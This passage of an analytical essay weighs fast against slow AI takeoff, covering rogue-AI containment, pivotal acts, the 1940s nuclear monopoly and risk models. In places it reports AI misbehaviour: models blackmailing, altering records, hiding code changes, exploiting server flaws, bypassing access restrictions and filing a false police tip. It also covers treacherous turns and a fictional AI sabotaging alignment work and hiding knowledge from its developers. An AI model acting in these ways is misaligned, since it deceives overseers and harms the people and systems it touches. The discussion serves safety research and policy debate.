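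Detecting a misaligned AI is only useful if others can then stop it. Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals, who exist in every society but rarely destroy one, because most people cooperate to restrain them. Similarly, if most AIs are aligned and attack is no easier than defence, the aligned AIs might contain and shut down a rogue one. If attack is much easier, a single rogue AI could do immense damage or take over before anyone could stop it.

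The comparison with crime also leaves out how unequal AIs could be. Police forces are stronger than almost any criminal, whereas a misaligned AI might be the most capable system in the world. Weaker AIs could still combine against it, as rival projects could against a leader. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a player who gets slightly ahead of computer opponents soon becomes unstoppable, but human opponents see this coming and form an alliance. If the allied AIs were also misaligned, however, they would be protecting themselves, and people might gain nothing.

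To contain the first powerful AI, the second has to be ready in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build a simple model of this:

- The first AI takes time T to complete its takeoff, then time A to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower any undefended rival. It can therefore strike at T + A.
- The second AI begins its takeoff after a lag L, also takes time T to complete it, and then needs time D to prepare a defence. It is safe from L + T + D onwards.

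Suppose two AIs each have a takeoff lasting T days, and the second starts L days after the first. If the first AI then needs A days to attack and the second needs D days to set up a defence, the first wins if T + A < L + T + D, which simplifies to A < L + D. If the lag is 90 days and a defence takes 10, an attack that takes 30 days succeeds and one that takes 180 days comes too late. As long as both takeoffs are the same length, it makes no difference whether they last a week or ten years.

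This result is a problem for the argument that a fast takeoff is desirable because it would leave one system in charge. In the model, a slow takeoff produces a single winner just as easily if attacks are quick, and a fast takeoff leaves several survivors if attacks are slow. Speed could still matter indirectly, for example by giving the leader a much more powerful attack before its rival is ready. The simplest form of the model leaves this out because it assumes that both takeoffs take equally long and treats the lag, attack time and defence time as separate quantities.

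The attacker also has an advantage in the model, because the second AI has to make up for its late start. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, someone who is fairly sure that the second AI will lag by months, while attacks and defences will take only days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more projects compete, because the next one is then likely to be closer behind. More developers could therefore help the second AI survive long enough to act as a check.

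Attackers may have a further advantage in computer security. Suppose a system has 100 equally obvious flaws, and attacker and defender each have time to find one. The defender has a 1% chance of finding the same flaw and stopping the attack. If the defender has time to find and fix 95 flaws, that chance rises to 95%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that attack is probably easier when both sides invest little, but that defence may gain the advantage as they invest more. A world that spent several years using AI to fix its software would probably be harder for a rogue AI to take over than one that had only a weekend to do so.

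Millidge points out that many of the defences that stop a misaligned AI from taking over would also stop an aligned one from removing its misaligned competitors. A single aligned AI could prevent others from building dangerous systems if these defences were weak, but a misaligned one could then take over just as easily. With strong defences, a leader would struggle to control others, though it would also have less need to.

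## Whether an aligned leader could prevent later failures

Even if the first project through takeoff gets alignment right, other developers will carry on, and one of them could build a misaligned superintelligence a year later. The fourth premise is that the leader could use its own AI to stop them, so humanity would need to get alignment right only once.

### What a pivotal act would have to achieve

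Yudkowsky calls such a step a "pivotal act", a single action that drastically improves humanity's prospects. In this debate, the term usually means an action by the first capable project that ends the danger from later ones. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Publishing a useful safety paper wouldn't count, because others could still build dangerous systems.

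A project with this plan could accept a fairly low standard of alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky asks only for an AI that can carry out a single superhuman engineering task without being almost certain to kill everyone. He doesn't require it to share human values exactly or come with a proof of safety.

To prevent later failures, the leader would need a powerful AI. Critch's essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that there are no "weak" pivotal acts, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop other developers. Such an AI might post well-informed arguments on social media, but that wouldn't keep a rival company from destroying the world six months later. The leader would therefore have to trust a very powerful system with a drastic task soon after building it.

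For the premise to hold, four things have to go right:

- The leader's AI is aligned, at least well enough for the task.
- It can act before another project catches up.
- The people who control it decide to act.
- The action does more good than harm.

If each of the four had an 80% chance of going right, given that those before it had, the chance of all four going right would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Some failures would be much worse than others. If the controllers are too afraid to act, the world is left with several competing developers, much as it would be after a slow takeoff. If they order a misaligned AI to seize the world's chips, they may cause the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

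### Milder ways to reduce the danger

A leader could also make later failures less likely without shutting anyone down. One reader of Critch's earlier essay, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), suggested defence, deterrence and help with coordination. In practice, a leader might:

- use its AI to repair the world's software and develop vaccines against engineered viruses;
- promise to shut down any AI that attacks people, and leave the others alone;
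- help governments track large collections of AI chips, so that nobody could train a dangerous system in secret;
- offer other countries a share of the benefits if they sign a treaty limiting their own development;
- give its safety methods to competitors, who might be glad to use them if they cost little.

Christiano thinks the search for one decisive act is a mistake. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that aligned AI can lower the risk by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. He adds that it can use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If aligned systems had already fixed the easy security flaws and taken the most profitable work, a misaligned newcomer would have fewer computers to steal and less money to make.

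The term "pivotal act" may push people towards dramatic plans. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* complained that it encourages "heroic actions", whereas people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways.

Most of the milder measures take time, and a fast takeoff doesn't lengthen the lead. Three months might be long enough for an AI to repair a lot of software, but it is very little time to negotiate and enforce a treaty. In a takeoff lasting several years, the leader could start negotiating while its AI was still fairly weak.

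Political help would also make the technical problem easier. Another reader of Critch's first essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which someone with unlimited technical power would need nobody's permission and someone with unlimited political power would need no advanced technology. The same reader noted that weaker, less general AI is safer to align and test. If governments had already agreed to register their chips, the leader's AI would only need to help the inspectors, but if they had refused, it would have to overpower them. A leader that acts alone may be spared competition from other AIs, but it needs a more powerful system than a leader with governments on its side.

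### How much a leader has to prevent

How drastic the leader's action has to be depends on what counts as success. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, Christiano says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, wants a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. Christiano wants to leave the next generation, by which he mostly means AIs, in a position about as good as ours. Those AIs would be smarter than people and know more about the systems they were building. They might solve the next alignment problem, or agree among themselves not to build anything more dangerous.

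If each generation of AIs has a 5% chance of failing to align the next, the chance of at least one failure over ten generations is about 40%. But if each generation halves the risk for the next, the total stays below 10% no matter how many generations follow. Christiano's aim is reasonable if AIs get better at alignment about as fast as the problem gets harder. If they don't, leaving the problem to them only delays the failure, and the case for having one project prevent it is stronger.

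The two aims also call for different kinds of AI. Christiano says MIRI is more willing to settle for a system that does one thing, while he cares more about aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI. His approach doesn't require the aligned AI to control anyone.

### Whether the AI and its controllers would act

An AI can be aligned without protecting the world from other AIs. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the goal of Christiano's research as AI assistants that can compete with unaligned ones and that only try to help their operators. It says explicitly that the research isn't meant to produce a "silver bullet". An assistant that kept its owner's accounts honestly and never harmed anyone would meet that goal, but it would do nothing about a reckless AI laboratory unless its owner asked.

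An aligned AI might refuse to carry out a pivotal act, such as burning the world's GPUs to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. A developer that wants a harmless AI will probably teach it not to break into computers, destroy property or override elected governments, and burning the GPUs could involve all three. The developer could allow an exception for emergencies, but the AI would then have to judge whether an emergency was real, and somebody might fool it. An AI without these scruples would be more useful for a pivotal act, but it would be just as useful to someone who stole it or to a new chief executive with worse intentions.

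The people in charge might also hesitate. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd suggests that they may not have the "chutzpah" to take over the world, even after their AI has explained the danger of letting others catch up. One commenter expected that AI companies would not try to block competitors, because doing so would be risky, probably illegal and generally none of their business. Herd thinks a government would be more likely to act, but also more likely to start a nuclear war by doing so.

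Christiano similarly objects that a project able to restrict everyone's access to powerful computers could also impose whatever world order it liked, so existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their survival. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world secretly and how strongly governments would respond. He admits that persuading governments to restrict dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still considers it much more likely than Yudkowsky considers human survival.

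### The harm in planning for it

Critch argues that planning a pivotal act does damage long before anyone has an AI that could carry it out. A laboratory that intends one day to shut down every competitor by hacking, physical sabotage or threats has to recruit people who accept that plan. Other organisations won't want to work with it, and as it grows, its staff will start to wonder which of their colleagues are still loyal. When the AI is ready, the staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

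Employees change jobs, so competitors would hear about the plan. The competitors would then fear for their property and perhaps their lives, which would give them another reason to build powerful AI first. Critch adds that a chief executive should be nervous about employing people willing to attack other companies for the greater good, because they might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their own company.

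He accepts much of the reasoning behind the plan, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that an unsafe project probably will if the world lets such projects continue. But the first successful project doesn't have to deal with the others by itself. On the way to AGI, it will probably develop other startling capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

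Critch supports building emergency tools to shut down runaway AI, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI developers to build them. He prefers a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. Some might make the internet much more secure, while others might design the pulse devices and governments might install them in their own territory.

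Defenders of pivotal acts replied that he was assuming a more cooperative world than the one they expect. They argued that if most institutions don't care about the danger, calling it the United Nations' job achieves nothing unless someone can persuade the United Nations to act. One wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter thought most supporters of pivotal acts would admit that such acts were unlikely to succeed, but would consider regulation even less likely to work.

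Yudkowsky replied that Critch's process sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. Other commenters doubted that a system complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI could be safe from hackers. One asked what an American system would do if it detected a rogue AI in Russia or China.

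These are serious problems with Critch's example, but they don't refute his complaint about private laboratories. A country that agrees to inspection by treaty is in a very different position from one that discovers a foreign company has destroyed its data centres. His predictions about how a laboratory with such a plan would behave are plausible but untested, and by his own account the leading AI companies of 2022 had no such plan.

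### Many aligned AIs under human control

Herd considers what happens if alignment works and nobody performs a pivotal act. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because that seems easier than giving an AI good values of its own and partly because the people in charge like power. He also expects a fairly slow takeoff, in which no AI could melt the world's chips with tiny robots. To stop rival projects, an AI would have to hack the existing ones and then watch the whole world for new ones, and this effort might fail or escalate into nuclear war.

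If nobody takes that risk, more and more people will control an AI that can improve itself. Eventually one of them may order it to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, design new weapons and take over. Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. The first to attack probably wins, so even someone who prefers peace has a reason not to wait.

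The risk that somebody gives the order rises with the number of players. If each player has a 1% chance per year of giving it, the chance that at least one of five does is about 5% a year, or 63% over 20 years. With a hundred players, it is 63% in the first year. Nuclear deterrence has survived a somewhat similar situation so far, as Herd points out, but with only nine countries.

One commenter found a contradiction in the argument. If the first attacker can win and keep everyone else down, that attack is itself a pivotal act, so a pivotal act can't be very difficult. If a pivotal act is too difficult, the attacker can't stop others from building new AIs and displacing it. Someone replying on the page conceded part of this but pointed out that an act can succeed and still be very bloody, so decent people might keep putting it off until the least decent person went first. Much of the argument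 then still holds, because the danger comes from differences in what people are willing to do.

Other commenters questioned whether attackers would have the advantage. One thought they might in biotechnology but doubted they would in every field. Another expected each owner's AI to warn that a fight would probably end in disaster and to look for a cooperative solution. A third argued that more players could strengthen deterrence, since everyone else is a natural ally against an aggressor. That would help only if the victims survived the first attack and could identify the attacker.

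A more hopeful suggestion was that a leader might find it much easier to prevent anyone else from taking over for the foreseeable future than to gain control of the world forever. The leader could then aim for a long pause while others worked on a permanent solution.

Herd was still not persuaded that many human-controlled superintelligences would be safe. He concluded that people might survive if a few governments controlled a handful of them, but not indefinitely. He hopes the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AI will see the danger for themselves. They could declare a worldwide moratorium, win other countries over by sharing the benefits, and enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. They would then use their obedient AI to work out how to build one with good values.

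Herd gives strong reasons to want some form of prevention, and a fast takeoff might make prevention less violent by giving the leader much better tools. But he places his own hope in a few governments acting together, which wouldn't require one project to be far ahead of all the others.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union from becoming the second. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) has the fullest comparison of this period with AI. It describes how the US government considered giving up its monopoly and heard calls to defend it by force, but did neither.

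In March 1946, a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear facility. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added stricter terms to the proposal. No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

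The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and leave punishment to each country's own laws. Neither side could accept the order of steps in the other's plan. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets while the United States still had its bombs, and the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before it could be sure that nobody else was arming. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

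Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Many American officials were also in no hurry to compromise, because they expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. In 1944, two government science advisers had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They were nearly right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

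American power also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own bomb quickly. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, writes that Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against his country. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small Soviet project into a crash programme. He became more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. This fits Critch's warning about how rivals respond to a threatening leader, although Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb anyway.

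Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Several generals favoured force, and the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. The idea of preventive war became widespread, according to the military historian Gentile, but leaders tended to speak of it cryptically because Americans liked to think their country never struck first.

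The public was tired of war, and the government knew too little about the Soviet programme to feel any urgency. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even targeted strikes would probably have led to a general war, with Soviet troops occupying Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Holloway recounts that in May 1949 a military committee concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities wouldn't defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely.

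The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons without having a decisive strategic advantage. This limits what the case can show about superintelligence, which might be able to disarm a rival without a war. It is also a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe stress, and one large shock could have changed the outcome. Still, it is a reason not to assume that whoever gets a dangerous technology first can keep it from everyone else. The visible gaps between AI developers in late 2026 are only months long, much shorter than the four-year American lead.

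Milder measures came later, when the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with partial controls on the spread of nuclear weapons. Britain and France had the bomb by 1960 and China by 1964, but there are still only nine nuclear powers. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) expresses uncertainty about which lessons carry over to AI, but suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The world has survived nine nuclear powers partly because none of them wanted a nuclear war, so partial enforcement would be less reassuring for AI if one misaligned superintelligence were enough to destroy everyone.

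### How AI might differ from the bomb

An AI leader might be able to monitor its rivals far more easily than the United States could in the 1940s. Software could continuously examine satellite images, power use and chip shipments, so the leader wouldn't have to guess how far behind they were. This software might also ease the conflict between inspection and security that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Herd mentions a proposal for an openly designed, encrypted surveillance system that would protect privacy, though he doesn't know whether it is possible. In principle, an AI inspector could look at everything in a data centre, report only whether the centre complied with the rules, and delete the rest.

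The country under inspection would still have to trust the inspector. In 1946, a Soviet physicist who advised his country's negotiators expected any international atomic authority to be "in reality, probably… American". An AI inspector trained by the leading project would raise the same suspicion, and it could be harder to check for hidden loyalties than a human official.

In other ways, AI looks harder to control than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies build most of it, that it is already used throughout the economy, and that entering the field takes fewer resources than building a bomb did. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, but a training run produces no explosion for them to detect. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack gains little from having more, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a country could safely stop.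 A government that agreed not to keep up would therefore be giving up more each year.

Unlike the United States in 1946, an AI leader would also face rivals able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even if it stopped every new training run, it would still have to deal with the models people had already downloaded.

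## What is lost when there is less time to correct mistakes

A leading project can prevent other people's failures only if its own AI is aligned, and the main argument against a fast takeoff is that it makes alignment much less likely. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would leave hardly any time for this.

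### What researchers could do with more time

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give several reasons to expect a better outcome from a slow takeoff. Safety researchers don't yet know what form a dangerous AI will take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff they could study something close to the system they had to make safe, which might make their work several times more valuable.

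Far more people would also work on AI safety if the danger looked imminent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the cause could then attract as much public support as climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much work as people had done on it before. Hiring more people doesn't speed up some research, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. A slow takeoff helps here too, because it leaves time for a longer series of experiments.

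If each hour of safety research became five times as useful and people spent a hundred times as many hours on it, they would make 500 times as much progress. That is probably too optimistic, because newcomers need training and many of them would work on the same few ideas. But even a tenth of that gain would be a fiftyfold increase.

A slow takeoff is also more likely to end with several powerful AIs, so one flawed system might not ruin everything if the others could contain it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't think a multipolar outcome is clearly better overall, so their case for a slow takeoff depends mainly on the extra research.

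They conclude that people should generally push for a slow takeoff, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one. Little work would get done during a fast takeoff, so anything finished beforehand would matter more. They even suggest it might be better to build AI modelled on the brain than AI with a clear internal design. A brain-like AI would be harder to understand and control, but for the same reason it might be worse at improving itself, which would slow the takeoff.

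### How developers find out what is wrong with a model

AI developers depend on trial and error because nobody writes a modern AI's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model does well on its tasks, and the developer then has to watch the model to find out what it has learned. Researchers can only partly interpret those numbers. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic has a method that turns some of a model's internal activity into readable text, but a developer still can't look inside a model and confirm that it has the right aims.

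Anthropic's work on blackmail shows how developers usually correct mistakes. The company put leading models in invented situations and found that they sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail. It then changed its training data and methods, and every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has reportedly had a perfect score on those tests. Anthropic has since described other failures, such as altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Its researchers want concrete examples so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them, which they can't do for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

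Tests caught the blackmail before it hurt anyone, but some flaws are discovered only after a model has acted in the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed several cases of unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and had worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.

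In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

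According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms. The gap looks obvious now, but apparently nobody noticed it until a model had filled one in. Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

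The tip did little harm, since the police system flagged it as spam, but its slow discovery matters for the argument about speed. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and an earlier incident took even longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude broke into real computer systems after a configuration error connected it to the internet. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

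A delay like that is bearable when the failure is minor and there is time to fix the next model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have paused some training and slowed some releases, though neither has stopped. If it takes two months to notice a flaw and another two to fix it, a three-year takeoff has room for nine rounds of correction, while a three-month takeoff ends before the first round is finished.

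AI could shorten those rounds. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The incident had stayed hidden because nobody had examined the right transcripts. A company that searched everything from the start might have found it within days.

A more serious limit is that some failures may never show up in weak systems. A misaligned AI might behave well while people can still correct it and turn against them once they no longer can, which researchers call a treacherous turn. People would then learn little about the most important failure from years of practice on weaker models. The case for a slow takeoff is strongest if powerful systems go wrong in roughly the same ways as weaker ones, which is more plausible when each system is only slightly more capable than the one before it.

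### When more time adds danger

Going slowly also has a downside. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who delays the operation might find a better surgeon but could die while waiting.

A state risk grows with the time someone spends in a dangerous condition, as when a patient waits for an operation. The operation itself carries a step risk, which comes from making a transition, however long it takes. During an AI takeoff, the main step risk is that the first superintelligence turns out to be misaligned. The state risk comes from living with AI that is powerful enough to help someone make a biological weapon or start a war, but not yet able to protect people from either.

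A simple sum shows how the two interact. Let T be the length of the takeoff in months, h the state risk added each month, and k the step risk if nobody did any safety research during the takeoff. If research halves the step risk every 12 months, then:

total hazard = hT + k × 2^(−T/12)

Suppose k is 0.4 and h is 0.01. A three-month takeoff adds 0.03 of state risk and leaves a step risk of about 0.34, for a total of 0.37. Over 12 months, the state risk rises to 0.12 but the step risk falls to 0.20, so the total is 0.32. Over 36 months, the step risk is only 0.05, but the state risk has reached 0.36 and the total is 0.41. (These totals are cumulative hazards. A hazard of 0.37 means about a 31% chance of catastrophe.)

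| State risk per month | Time for research to halve the step risk | 3-month takeoff | 12-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 months | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.002 | 12 months | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 60 months | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 1 month | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The table only shows what the answer depends on. With a state risk of 0.01 a month and a 12-month halving time, the safest takeoff lasts a little over 14 months. If the state risk is 0.002 a month, it lasts about three and a half years. Above roughly 0.023 a month, the fastest takeoff is the safest, because research never reduces the step risk quickly enough to offset the state risk added by waiting.

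The third row gives the same answer for a different reason. Waiting gains little if it takes five years of research to halve the step risk. One could therefore defend a fast takeoff by arguing that the world would be extremely dangerous during the takeoff, or that safety researchers would learn very little. Neither is a reason to think that a fast takeoff makes alignment easier. In Gan's model, which uses forecasters' figures instead of invented ones, what researchers learn in a slower takeoff outweighs the added exposure to risk.

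The state risk would probably also change during the takeoff. Bostrom thinks that if the death rate shifts dramatically around the time AGI becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than to fall, because of new weapons, drone swarms or a major war. Medical advances would take longer to affect the death rate, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials. If he is right, the worst stage to spend extra time in would be when AI is almost superintelligent.

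*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs state risk against step risk. Binder was surprised at how easily a step risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. With better safety techniques, they might then launch a system they would otherwise have considered too dangerous, so spreading those techniques wouldn't always make the world safer.

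### Why freedom from rivals may come too late

Freedom from rivals helps a project only if it comes in time to correct mistakes. In a fast takeoff, the leader gets far ahead only once it has a superintelligence, with whatever aims its training gave it. If that system is aligned, the project has much less need of extra years for safety work, and if it is misaligned, it may not let anyone retrain it. The project therefore has to do its most important safety work in the weeks before it pulls ahead, when it is least free to slow down.

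The project could in principle pause when its AI was about as capable as a good human researcher, do its safety work then, and continue before the rival caught up. But a fast takeoff doesn't lengthen the lead, so a project three months ahead gets at most three months of safety work. In the first row of the table, three months of research reduces the step risk only from 0.40 to 0.34, and halving that risk would take a year.

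Pausing partway also makes the takeoff slower. A three-week takeoff with a ten-week pause in the middle lasts thirteen weeks, and the safety benefit comes from the pause.

### How much a short pause could achieve

Bostrom gives the best reason to think that even a few months could be valuable. Until AGI exists, researchers have to practise on weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once it exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress to follow, which he calls a "safety windfall".

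His model divides the period after AGI becomes possible into four stages. Safety research goes very fast for a few weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years, and finally becomes very slow. He favors moving quickly to AGI and then slowly to deployment. In many of the cases he tries, the best plan is to pause for between a few months and a few years before deploying the system.

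In Bostrom's view, one of the more attractive kinds of pause is one that the leading project takes while it is still ahead. It needs no new regulator, and it can't become a permanent ban because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger were clear enough, the competitor might agree to stop too. But he also notes that nobody can currently tell who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

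Those few months may not be enough even by Bostrom's standards. His simplest formula calculates the ideal delay from the initial risk, the speed of safety research and the ordinary death rate. He puts the death rate at 2.5% a year, or about 0.2% a month, which is the same as the state risk in the second row of the table. If the initial risk is 40% and halves every year, the ideal delay is about 3.6 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 3%. A three-month lead would cover only a fifteenth of that delay.

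The size of the windfall is also an assumption. Nobody has had an AGI to study, so the fast early stages in Bostrom's model come from reasoning about what researchers could do with one. Researchers would also need the AGI to stop improving while they studied it. If the takeoff went from human level to superintelligence in a few days, they would get no windfall unless somebody stopped it at exactly the right moment.

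In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, many of whom will die of disease or old age while they wait for superintelligence. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400. On those figures, launching immediately is better than never launching unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97%. Someone who cared mainly about whether humanity survived would leave ordinary deaths out of the calculation and would be willing to wait much longer. Bostrom acknowledges in his online introduction to the paper that choosing the best date overall would mean weighing other important factors he hasn't covered.

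In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His objection applies best to Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards AGI. Bostrom also advises pausing before deploying it, but that needs time that competition and a fast takeoff would both take away.

### A fictional project that spends its lead

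*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a work of fiction, gives the most detailed picture of a company trying to use its lead. OpenBrain, an American company, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In September 2027, OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, is making a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. Researchers then find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment work. In one of the story's two endings, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

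OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, giving it five times as much alignment expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research, and the copies contradict one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to an older model and trains a new one, Safer-1, that has to reason in plain English so that people can read its thoughts. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. By January 2028 the team has used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned.

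The repair takes about three months, and OpenBrain's two-month lead is gone by December, before the work is finished. OpenBrain recovers only because the American president shuts down the five next-largest American projects and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

The story supports part of the case for having a lead. DeepCent suspects that its own AI has the same flaw, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick method that seems likely to work. OpenBrain has more room to be careful, though not enough.

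AI 2027 does not support the idea that speed helps. In the ending where nobody slows down, AI takes nine months to go from matching the best human programmers to full superintelligence, which is long enough for researchers to notice a problem, a newspaper to publish their memo and a committee to meet. A one-week takeoff would have ended before the committee voted. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that neither ending is a recommendation, and they wrote the slowdown ending to show how people might most plausibly stay in control from that starting point. A story can't prove that the repair in that ending would take three months, or that it would work.

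### Whether AI could do years of safety research in weeks

The lead might matter less if AI did the safety research. In three months, hundreds of thousands of tireless AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, could each do decades of work. In *AI 2027*, AIs do most of the thinking behind the new alignment method and write all of the code, which would have taken hundreds of top human researchers many years.

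In the last row of the table, AI researchers halve the step risk every month instead of every year. A three-month takeoff would then have a total hazard of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a three-year one, and the ideal length would be about five months. The best technical argument for a short takeoff is that the abilities that make it fast would also speed up the research that lowers the step risk.

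Someone has to check the results, which limits how much AI can speed up the research. Suppose a research programme would take people 12 months, and a quarter of that time is spent on checking. If AI does everything else 50 times as fast, nine months of work shrinks to about five days, but the checking still takes three months. The whole programme then goes less than four times as fast and uses up the entire lead. If checking is only a tenth of the work, the programme takes about six weeks.

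The project could let AI do the checking too, but if it accepted the results without question, it would be trusting the same AI that the research is meant to test. In the story, Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read an AI's thoughts from its internal numbers. It hides this from the company because it plans to use the knowledge to make its successor loyal to itself.

People can reduce this danger by using a weaker AI that they trust more, or by asking several isolated copies of an AI the same question and comparing their answers. OpenBrain does both. But these methods slow the work down, and the second works only if the copies can't agree on a false answer in advance.

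AI would also speed up capability research, perhaps more than safety research. A developer can quickly tell whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher on a test, but it is much harder to tell whether a new training method has made a model honest or only better at appearing honest. If AI made capability research 50 times as fast and safety research 10 times as fast, the project would reach superintelligence having done less safety work than if people had done all the research themselves.

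### One clear threshold or many small steps

A fast takeoff might also make people more careful. When a danger builds up gradually, each step looks much like the last, and after a few harmless steps people may stop checking carefully. A single dramatic step is more likely to prompt a thorough investigation. For example, physicists worked out whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, and scientists at CERN examined whether their particle collider could destroy the Earth.

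Small risks add up. If a slow takeoff has 20 steps and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. A single leap with a 30% risk would be slightly safer, at 15%, if a thorough review prevented half of the disasters. But the leap would give people nothing to learn from, whereas a minor accident on the third of 20 steps could make the remaining 17 safer.

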